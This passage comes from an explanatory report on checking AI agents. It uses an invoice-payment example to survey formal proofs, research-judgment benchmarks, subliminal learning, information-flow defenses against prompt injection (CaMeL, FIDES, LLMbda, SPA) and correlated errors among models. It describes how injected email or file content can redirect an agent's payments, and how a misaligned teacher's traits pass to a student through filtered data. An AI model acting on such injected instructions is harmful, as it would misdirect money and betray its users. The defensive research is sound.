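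Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct statement. VP ≠ VNP sounds much like P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proof leaves P ≠ NP open. A service that received the theorem and reported that P ≠ NP was settled would be making a semantic error, even though Lean had checked the message completely.

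Writing a formal statement and proof can take a surprising amount of work. Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short proof that relies on a computer being able to combine some strings of bits, using simple logical operations, in polynomial time. This step was so obvious that he had left it out of his earlier account, but formalising it in Lean turned out to be very complicated. Between his first draft and publication, however, OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of the results he had used to show how hard formalisation was, and he wondered whether readers should ignore the post.

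### Checking the invoice

No proof can establish who owns a bank account, so the invoice system has to use weaker checks, which differ in what they compare the message with.

| Check | What it compares the record with | An error it stops | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | A limit of €5,000 | €12,500 instead of €1,250 | €2,150 instead of €1,250 |
| Arithmetic | The record's other figures | A total that is not the sum of net price and tax | 25 percent tax on goods taxed at 10 percent |
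| Order lookup | The company's own order | Any amount that differs from the order | An amount that was already wrong in the order |
| Supplier lookup | The account on file | A stranger's account in an email | A stranger's account that someone has already put in the file |
| Test invoices | Known correct payments | A planner that treats net prices as gross | A kind of invoice that the tests left out |

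The first four checks examine each record as it arrives. Range checks take little computation and always return a result, but most wrong amounts are plausible. The lookups are much more selective, but they also stop some correct records, such as a bill with a genuine delivery charge, so the company needs a way to resolve mismatches between the bill and the order.

Tests examine the service instead of the individual record. If the service handles 3,000 randomly chosen invoices correctly, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, since a service with that error rate would handle all 3,000 correctly only about 5 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that future invoices resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker's invoices.

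### Judging research proposals

Some tasks have no database to consult and no agreed test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models can choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers reported strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points.

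The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60 percent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would do so in 77 percent. They randomly picked one score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and compared the two. A more usual comparison, in which one researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent but was possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

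Guessing would score 50 percent, and each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more effort. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used very little text to reason and apparently had no web search. A more basic problem is that the benchmark's answers are opinions, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The researchers' estimated agreement was only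 53 percent before discussion and without the filter for confidence.

AI systems do much better at research when an experiment produces a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents public benchmarks for ten problems, such as deception, and let them develop training methods to reduce each one. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for open-ended AI research tasks and needed less than half the computing power of the best human attempt to reach the same score.

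frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can hand such tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result. But a score has the same weakness as a formal statement, since a method can raise it without achieving what people wanted. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by trying their methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised, in longer conversations and on larger models. Somebody also has to decide which score is worth raising, and that is closer to the kind of judgment *TASTE* tests.

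### Subliminal learning

A checker can also judge every message correctly and still miss how the messages will affect a model trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

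The same happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of the test questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

The simplest version of the mathematics explains how unrelated data can do this. Let Δ be the small change in the original model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how each part of the output responds to each parameter. If the student starts from the same original model and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its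 parameters move by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of this movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to

Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input can therefore move the student towards the trait, but not away from it. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this.

The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same or nearly the same parameters. In the experiments, traits generally did not pass between models with different origins, for example from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) traced much of the effect to a small number of positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Excluding the tokens at those positions from training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed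 it.

Ordinary messages between services don't pass on traits in this way, because reading a message leaves the receiver's parameters unchanged. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's context instead of training on them, the preference did not reliably appear. A list of invoice totals will not give the planner the reader's habits. The risk would arise if the company later trained the planner on thousands of the reader's old records and both services used the same base model. Every record might be accurate, so checking them against the invoices would not reveal the problem. An origin label, which records where data came from whatever its content, could show that the records all came from the reader.

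## Tracking where content came from and limiting what it can do

Information-flow control uses labels showing where data came from to restrict what a system may do. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* breaks this into three steps. Software outside the model labels all incoming data, works out a label for everything the agent produces from that data, and checks the labels before each action. The software doesn't assess whether a message is manipulative, so it avoids the limits of content filters but also can't detect that a message is false.

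### Labels and Biba's rule

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a well-defined combination. The smallest useful lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T below U. Writing ⊔ for "combined with",

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

In general, combining two labels gives the lowest label that is at or above both. A result is untrusted if any untrusted source influenced it, however many trusted sources also contributed.

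Confidentiality labels, which record who may read the data, combine in a similar way. In Microsoft's example, Alex's assistant writes a reply using two emails Alex received, one with sales figures from Priya and one with a question from Marco. The reply gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant may not send it to Marco without asking. Sets of possible authors, however, grow when sources are combined, because anyone who could have written part of either source could have influenced the result.

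The most important rule for the invoice system is Kenneth Biba's, from the 1970s: low-integrity data must not influence a high-integrity action. For an action that requires trusted inputs, Costa and colleagues express this as

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument *n*) = T,

where ℓ(call) is the label of the decision to act. The decision needs its own label because an attacker could do harm by triggering a payment even if every detail of the payment came from the company's records.

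### The invoice email, step by step

Suppose the payment service requires a trusted decision and trusted arguments, and the planner reads the reader's record directly.

1. The email comes from outside the company, so the software labels it U.
2. The reader fills in its record. Nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's context influenced which words in its output, so every field gets the label of the whole context, U.
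3. The planner retrieves the matching order, which has the label T. Its context now contains both, and T ⊔ U = U.
4. The planner decides to pay. The decision, the amount and the account all come from that context, so all three get the label U, even if the planner copied the amount from the order.
5. The payment service refuses.

The attacker gets nothing, but neither does any supplier, because an honest invoice produces exactly the same labels.

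The company can pay someone only if it keeps the email out of the planner's context. Suppose an employee asks the system to pay the invoice that supplier 17 sent today. The request is trusted, and the planner needs nothing else to write a plan. In this plan, the reader extracts the amount and stores it as *amount*. The software then looks up supplier 17's account in the supplier file and pays *amount* to that account. The decision to pay keeps the label T because the figure never enters the planner's context. The account also has the label T because it comes from the company's file. Only *amount* has the label U.

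The company can now set a separate requirement for each part of the payment. The decision and the account must be trusted, while the amount may be untrusted up to a limit of €5,000. White text in the invoice could still make the reader report a wrong amount, but it could not redirect the money or add a second payment.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this kind of separation without labels. A *privileged* model takes requests from the user and can use tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because it might "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program, the controller, handles everything that passes between them.

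If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as a variable, $VAR1. It passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and signals to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model, which never receives the summary itself, then instructs the controller to display $VAR2. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model may return a category to the privileged model if the controller confirms that it is on a fixed list.

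Willison offered no proof or test results and called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model can defeat the whole design. An attacker might also persuade the user to copy private text from the screen into a malicious website.

The pattern protects the choice of actions better than the values they use. If the quarantined model puts an attacker's bank account in a variable, the controller will pass it to the payment service like any other value. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also checks the values. Willison explained in a later post that CaMeL converts the user's request into a Python-like program, then checks what goes into and comes out of each step. The program's interpreter labels values by their source, and each sensitive tool has a policy that determines which values it may accept. A payment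 policy could reject any account that came from an email.

CaMeL has no proof that it tracks labels correctly, and its developers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. With its policy checks off, it completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model.

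Among the attacked runs that Garby and colleagues could score, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. On these tasks, separating the two models already stopped over 99 percent of attacks. The checks stopped the rest but halved the work CaMeL completed. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. CaMeL completed a far smaller share of tasks in the *Trident* tests, where almost every plan depended on outside data.

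### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides data from the planner more selectively. It replaces a tool's result with a variable only if showing the result would change the label of the planner's context. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model answer a question about it and store the answer in a new variable. It can also read a variable's contents, but its context then takes on the variable's label, and any tool that requires a trusted context will reject its later calls.

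Costa and colleagues showed that this kind of label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents a system's actions from copying secret data into public places, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the system takes. If an assistant emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above €1 million, the email reveals something about the balance even if the text never mentions it. Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive because it would ban nearly every tool that writes public data once the agent had used a tool that can read secrets. Their proof assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input.

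Without policy checks, 152 attacks in the AgentDojo tests succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either agent. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo misjudged or that did no harm.

The policy checks therefore stopped the attacks even for an agent that hid nothing. The benefit of hiding untrusted data was that FIDES could complete more tasks with the checks on:

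| AgentDojo tasks | Basic agent, checks off | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the four groups, the basic agent completed 84 percent of tasks without checks and 42 percent with them, while FIDES completed 50 percent with them. Travel was the exception because many of its tools could act on untrusted data without breaking the policy, so the checks didn't reduce the basic agent's completion rate, while GPT-4o often mishandled variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

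Better models can't recover every task lost under FIDES. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked these by design because the files were untrusted.

### A proof for every program

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how earlier designs track labels, and built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which they could prove that the tracking works. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. A program can copy a conversation, ask a question in the copy and then discard the copy, or it can clear a conversation and start again. Programmers can use these operations to build the two-model pattern or a different arrangement. A model may also reply with a program, which runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.

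Their theorem is a version of noninterference for programs whose outputs vary randomly. Suppose a program always finishes, and it is run from two starting states with the same trusted data but different untrusted data. The theorem guarantees that the trusted part of the result has the same probability distribution in both cases. The untrusted part may differ.

A program might also stop early, for example because a policy check fails, or run forever. Untrusted data may influence whether this happens. The theorem then guarantees that some ω, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, satisfies

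μ(*x*) ≤ ω(*x*) and ν(*x*) ≤ ω(*x*) for every *x*.

Suppose that with one batch of emails the program decides "pay" with probability 0.60 and "hold" with probability 0.37, and otherwise never finishes. With another batch the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.40. An ω of 0.60 for "pay" and 0.40 for "hold" satisfies the condition, so the theorem permits this difference. Garby and colleagues also proved that

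½ Σ |μ(*x*) − ν(*x*)| ≤ the average probability of not finishing.

Here the program fails to finish with probability 0.03 in one case and 0.01 in the other, an average of 0.02. The left side is also 0.02, the most the bound allows.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that models write during a run. The proof assistant Lean checked it, and the software that runs the agents is written in Lean and covered by the proofs. But the company still has to label its data sources correctly and put checks on its sensitive tools. The theorem treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation.

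In an agent written in LLMbda, a model writes a plan and practises it in a simulated world until it works, then runs it on the real data. Real outside data can't influence the plan through error messages from failed attempts, because those attempts all happen in the simulation. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. These results are close to CaMeL's with its checks off, although each completion rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

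Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Many were easy to stop because in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairings, the plan for the task would never include the action the attacker needed. Both successes were among the 423 runs of the other 47 pairings.

In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent carried out the plan the user had asked for, but with the attacker's payment details. Garby and colleagues report that the same attack succeeded in the CaMeL developers' own evaluation, and that the developers too considered it out of scope. Labels could have stopped the attack only by forbidding all payments based on the file, including the one the user wanted.

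*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a programming language's type system to get similarly wide coverage. The agent writes programs, and before they run, a type checker rejects any that could break the policy. In one example, an agent that compiles bibliographies can save only entries that it fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. It can sort and filter the entries freely, but it cannot turn text it wrote itself into an entry of the required type.

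### Labels that last beyond one conversation

Many agents keep information for later, and a label that disappears at the end of a conversation can't protect them. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, which include an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. If the agent stored the account details without a label, nothing on Tuesday shows that they came from an email.

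Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores a label with every saved value and restores it whenever a plan retrieves the value. The planner for a later request receives a description of what the value represents and which request produced it, but not the value itself. That description is enough to write a plan that uses the value. The planner writes one complete plan for each request, and a separate program checks the labels along every branch before any tool runs. If a plan makes a payment only when some untrusted text contains the word "urgent", the payment counts as untrusted even if its amount and account are trusted.

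The evaluation used AgentDojo's standard tests and an extended set with tasks that continue over several requests. With label checks on, attacks succeeded in none of the standard tests and 0.2 percent of the longer ones. The checks also reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on the standard tests and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on the longer ones, mainly because they rejected plans that passed outside data to protected tools. Hiding the stored values was less of a problem, since later requests still retrieved the value they needed 89.9 percent of the time when it was available.

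Stored labels need protection too. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that tracks how a document saved in one session influences a report written days later. According to *MemLineage* (2026), which also attaches labels to memory entries, NeuroTaint does not protect its labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory store could relabel an entry as trusted. In the invoice system, the reader must therefore be unable to change labels, which ordinary resource isolation can ensure.

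### When almost everything is untrusted

The "untrusted" label spreads easily because any amount of untrusted data makes a result untrusted. Suppose 5 percent of a company's documents contain outside content. If the planner reads 20 documents chosen at random, the chance that its context is still trusted is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. After 60 documents, it is below 5 percent. Most of the untrusted documents may have had no influence on the planner's decision, but the software can't determine which ones did.

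*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this *label explosion* and treats it as an open problem. It suggests measuring how much each input influences a model's output, for example by removing the input and checking whether the model's actions change. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates it using only those messages. The new response can have a more permissive label because the other messages were not in the model's input. An agent can also use separate contexts for separate jobs, as in the two-model pattern.

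Some tasks still require untrusted data to influence a protected action. For these, designers use *endorsement*, an explicit step that raises the trust given to a piece of data, ideally after a stated check. In LLMbda, a program has to name the data it endorses, so an auditor can find every exception. Without endorsement, Garby and colleagues' agent completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5.

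The two successful attacks depended on endorsement. Noninterference no longer protects actions that use endorsed data, because endorsement is meant to let that data influence them. Garby and colleagues still proved that endorsement cannot leak secrets, whatever untrusted data an attacker chooses. They also had the model choose what to endorse while writing the plan, before it saw any outside data, so an attacker could not get it to endorse more.

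A label change is only as reliable as the check behind it. Matching the reader's amount against the order gives the software evidence for the figure, but checking that the field contains a number does not, and endorsing the amount on that basis is a form of semantic laundering. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes a similar point about structured tool calls, where checking a value's format does not establish that it has the authority to cause an action.

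Santos-Grueiro's solution is to make each endorsement valid for only one purpose. An agent may use a file path from an error log to determine which file to edit, but it can't use the log to choose which command to run or to mark the change as approved. For an invoice, the company could endorse the figure as the amount to pay without letting anything else in the email determine whether a manager needs to approve it. In 400 tests on code repositories, Santos-Grueiro's system completed 231 tasks safely and allowed no unauthorised actions.

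A person can also make an exception by approving a blocked action. Willison doubted that this works well, because users learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

### Narrow channels

Another option is to accept untrusted data for a protected action only if the data can carry very little information. FIDES can include a data type in each label and rank the types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice of eight options carries three, and free text ranks highest because it has no fixed limit. The planner could ask an isolated model whether an email requests a meeting and receive an answer labelled "untrusted, yes or no". A policy might let this answer influence the calendar but reject untrusted free text.

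*Twin Agent* (2026) groups FIDES with a design by Jacob and colleagues because both give the planner a restricted version of untrusted information instead of hiding it completely. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the version of FIDES they tested on AgentDojo, so the results do not show how well typed answers work.

Garby and colleagues use the same idea to justify some endorsements. In their example, a model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category and uses it as the subject line of a reply. An attacker who controls the email can choose among the subject lines but can't write a new one.

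The number of bits limits how many outcomes an attacker can cause. With three bits there are at most eight, so a designer can examine all of them in advance and remove any that would be unacceptable. A free-text message has too many possible outcomes to check this way.

But the number of bits doesn't measure how much harm a message can do. Suppose the reader tells the planner only whether to pay or hold each invoice. One wrong "pay" on a fraudulent €4,900 invoice loses the full amount, which is as much as an attacker could have got from that invoice through a wider channel. A 500-word note that goes only into an archive can carry thousands of bits without doing any harm. The average amount of information is an even worse guide. If the reader answers "pay" for 999 of every 1,000 invoices, Shannon's formula gives an average of about 0.01 bits per answer, but the company may still lose €4,900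 from a single wrong answer.

To limit the loss, the company has to limit the payments themselves. If it makes at most ten payments a day based on the reader's answers, each of up to €5,000, wrong answers can cost it no more than €50,000 a day, whether each answer carries one bit or three.

### Deployment

These designs had begun to appear in products by 2026, mostly as experiments. Microsoft released FIDES that May as an opt-in feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats results from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a company forgot to label its email tool, FIDES would therefore treat an attacker's email as trusted, like the company's own records. Once the agent reads one untrusted item, the rest of its run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes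 the item.

Microsoft and GitHub also added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a command window. The checks did not yet cover all of the assistant's tools. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol can label files and issues from public code repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This labeling is easy to automate, but an employee can still copy an attacker's text into a private repository, where it could be labeled trusted.

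### Correct labels on false data

If the labels are correct and no endorsements are careless, nothing an attacker writes in an email can determine the invoice system's action or the account it uses. No content filter could guarantee this. The planner doesn't have to recognise the attack, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

The amount has no such protection. If the reader misreads €1,250 as €2,150, the figure correctly gets the label U, falls below the €5,000 limit and goes to the payment service, so the company pays €900 too much. A net price in the "amount" field also passes, because net and gross prices from the same email have the same label.

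Labels can also block correct data. If a supplier changes banks and announces it by email, the new account is labeled untrusted and the payment service refuses it. The company could phone the supplier on a number it already has and then endorse the account. The call provides evidence of who owns the account, which the label does not.

A digital signature on the email would be weaker evidence. It could show that the email came from the supplier, but the supplier might have charged the wrong rate of tax. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against automatically trusting data because it has been authenticated, since authentication establishes where data came from, not whether it is safe or correct.

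Trusted sources can also be wrong. The type checker that Zhou and colleagues use can guarantee that a bibliography entry came from DBLP, but if DBLP has the wrong year, so will the bibliography. If an employee mistypes an account number in the supplier file, the wrong number still has the label T, so every later payment to that supplier satisfies Biba's rule.

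## Shared misconceptions: the same error on both sides of a boundary

Partitions, checkers and labels all control what passes from one service to another, but two services can share a misconception without anything passing between them. In the tax example, the reader and the planner both applied 25 percent to goods taxed at 10 percent. If the company had cut the channel between them and given each its own copy of the invoice, the arrangement would have satisfied noninterference, since nothing the reader received could have affected the planner. Both would still have approved the wrong total, and the company would still have lost €150.

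Aircraft designers face the same problem. Rushby describes the whole thrust of certification as ensuring that failures are independent, and individually improbable, wherever a combination of them could be catastrophic. A design fault in the autothrottle is serious, but the aircraft can survive it if the automatic landing system doesn't fail at the same time. Partitioning preserves this independence by preventing a fault in one from spreading to the other through a shared computer. But it can't create independence that doesn't already exist. If both programs contain the same wrong formula, they will fail together even on separate computers.

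Two errors are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. If two services each get 1 invoice in 100 wrong and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 1 in 10,000. A common cause makes joint errors more frequent. It might be a shared model, similar training data, a rule that changed after training, or a hard question.

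### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people are experimenting with many versions again.

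The method works best if separately written programs fail independently. To test whether they do, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

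The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 130 such inputs, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the cosines of two different small angles can round to the same value. Others forgot one of the two cases when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that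 some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the Knight and Leveson experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as blaming a casual programming process and inadequate testing. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

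Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count. A vote goes wrong when most of the programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that if they affect the same unusual case. They found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. They also reported that a NASA-led group had examined 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), which addressed this question. Another critic, Michael Lyu, still called fault correlation a debatable topic years later in Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

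Voting helped a great deal, though the dispute can obscure this. According to the reply, a single program in the 1986 experiment failed on about 700 inputs per million, while a majority of three failed on about 40, making failures some 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on only about 1 input per million, making failures more than 600 times rarer. Knight and Leveson never concluded that the method doesn't work, only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

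Independence is also hard to confirm. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Even for invoices, a company would have to check about 3 million and find no joint error to be 95 percent confident that two services are both wrong on fewer than one invoice in a million.

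### The probability of a shared error

A short formula shows how much depends on correlation. Let *p*₁ be the probability that one service accepts a false claim, and *p*₂ the probability that a second service does. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as they coincide more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept the claim as

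*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the reader accepts 10 percent of false claims and the planner accepts 5 percent. The product is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent, and the square root is about 0.065. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and 0.5 percent of false claims pass both services. The most that can pass both is 5 percent, because the planner accepts only that many. This happens if the reader accepts every false claim that the planner accepts.

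So out of 1,000 false claims, the planner accepts 50. If the errors are independent, the reader objects to 45 of those, and in the worst case it objects to none. Each service is equally accurate in both cases, so the company cannot find out which case it is in by measuring the services separately.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

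Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their wrong answers. Even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities, more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers. Buying two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. Two models might pick the same tempting option without having learned the same falsehood. The figures also cover only cases where both models are wrong, so more accurate models can agree in a larger share of these cases and still make fewer shared errors overall.

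A model that checks another model's work can make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model underestimated the accuracy of models better than itself and overestimated the accuracy of worse ones. The overestimate arose because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which a model answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the graduate-level science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48 percent of those questions. GPT-4.1 is old by now, but a newer model can also repeat the same mistake.

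### Voting between models

A company could have several models check each invoice and follow the majority. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested this approach on 305 multiple-choice questions about the law, a subject close to tax rates. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so on about 14 percent of them the vote failed even though a model had chosen the correct answer.

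Weak models in the group explain part of this, since the worst scored only 57.7 percent and its vote counted as much as the best model's. But the 15 models averaged about 75 percent, and a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98 percent of the time. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from correlated errors. The vote did beat the average model, and comparing it with Gemini is slightly unfair because a company without an answer key wouldn't know which model to pick.

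Some shared causes were easy to identify. The models had no internet access, and one of the hardest questions concerned a 2024 court ruling issued after their training. Others depended on a document the models hadn't received. Adding more models with the same gaps would not have helped.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

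*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about 2.18 effective votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At this correlation, no number of judges could provide more than about 2.6 (1 / 0.391). The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8 percent. On two similar sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

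Choosing one judge per family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tried weighting the votes, but the methods that gave stable results recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when they could use some of the correct answers to set the weights.

The "correct" answer in these tests was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the judges provided only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with fixed answers. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That comparison is less secure, because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing people's answers at random and judged them against the majority of the same people.

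The panel was still more reliable when its judges agreed. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, far more than the 0.02 percent that independence would predict. When any judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9 percent of the time. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to stop and check. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish State Railways ran two programs and turned signals red if their results differed. The invoice system could similarly hold any payment on which two models disagree, but that would not stop the tax error, because the models agree on it.

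### When every model is wrong

A company might instead try to pick the right model for each question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) showed that no method that selects one of the models' answers can exceed an accuracy of 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, every model got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent, and a perfect selector would have scored 94.8 percent.

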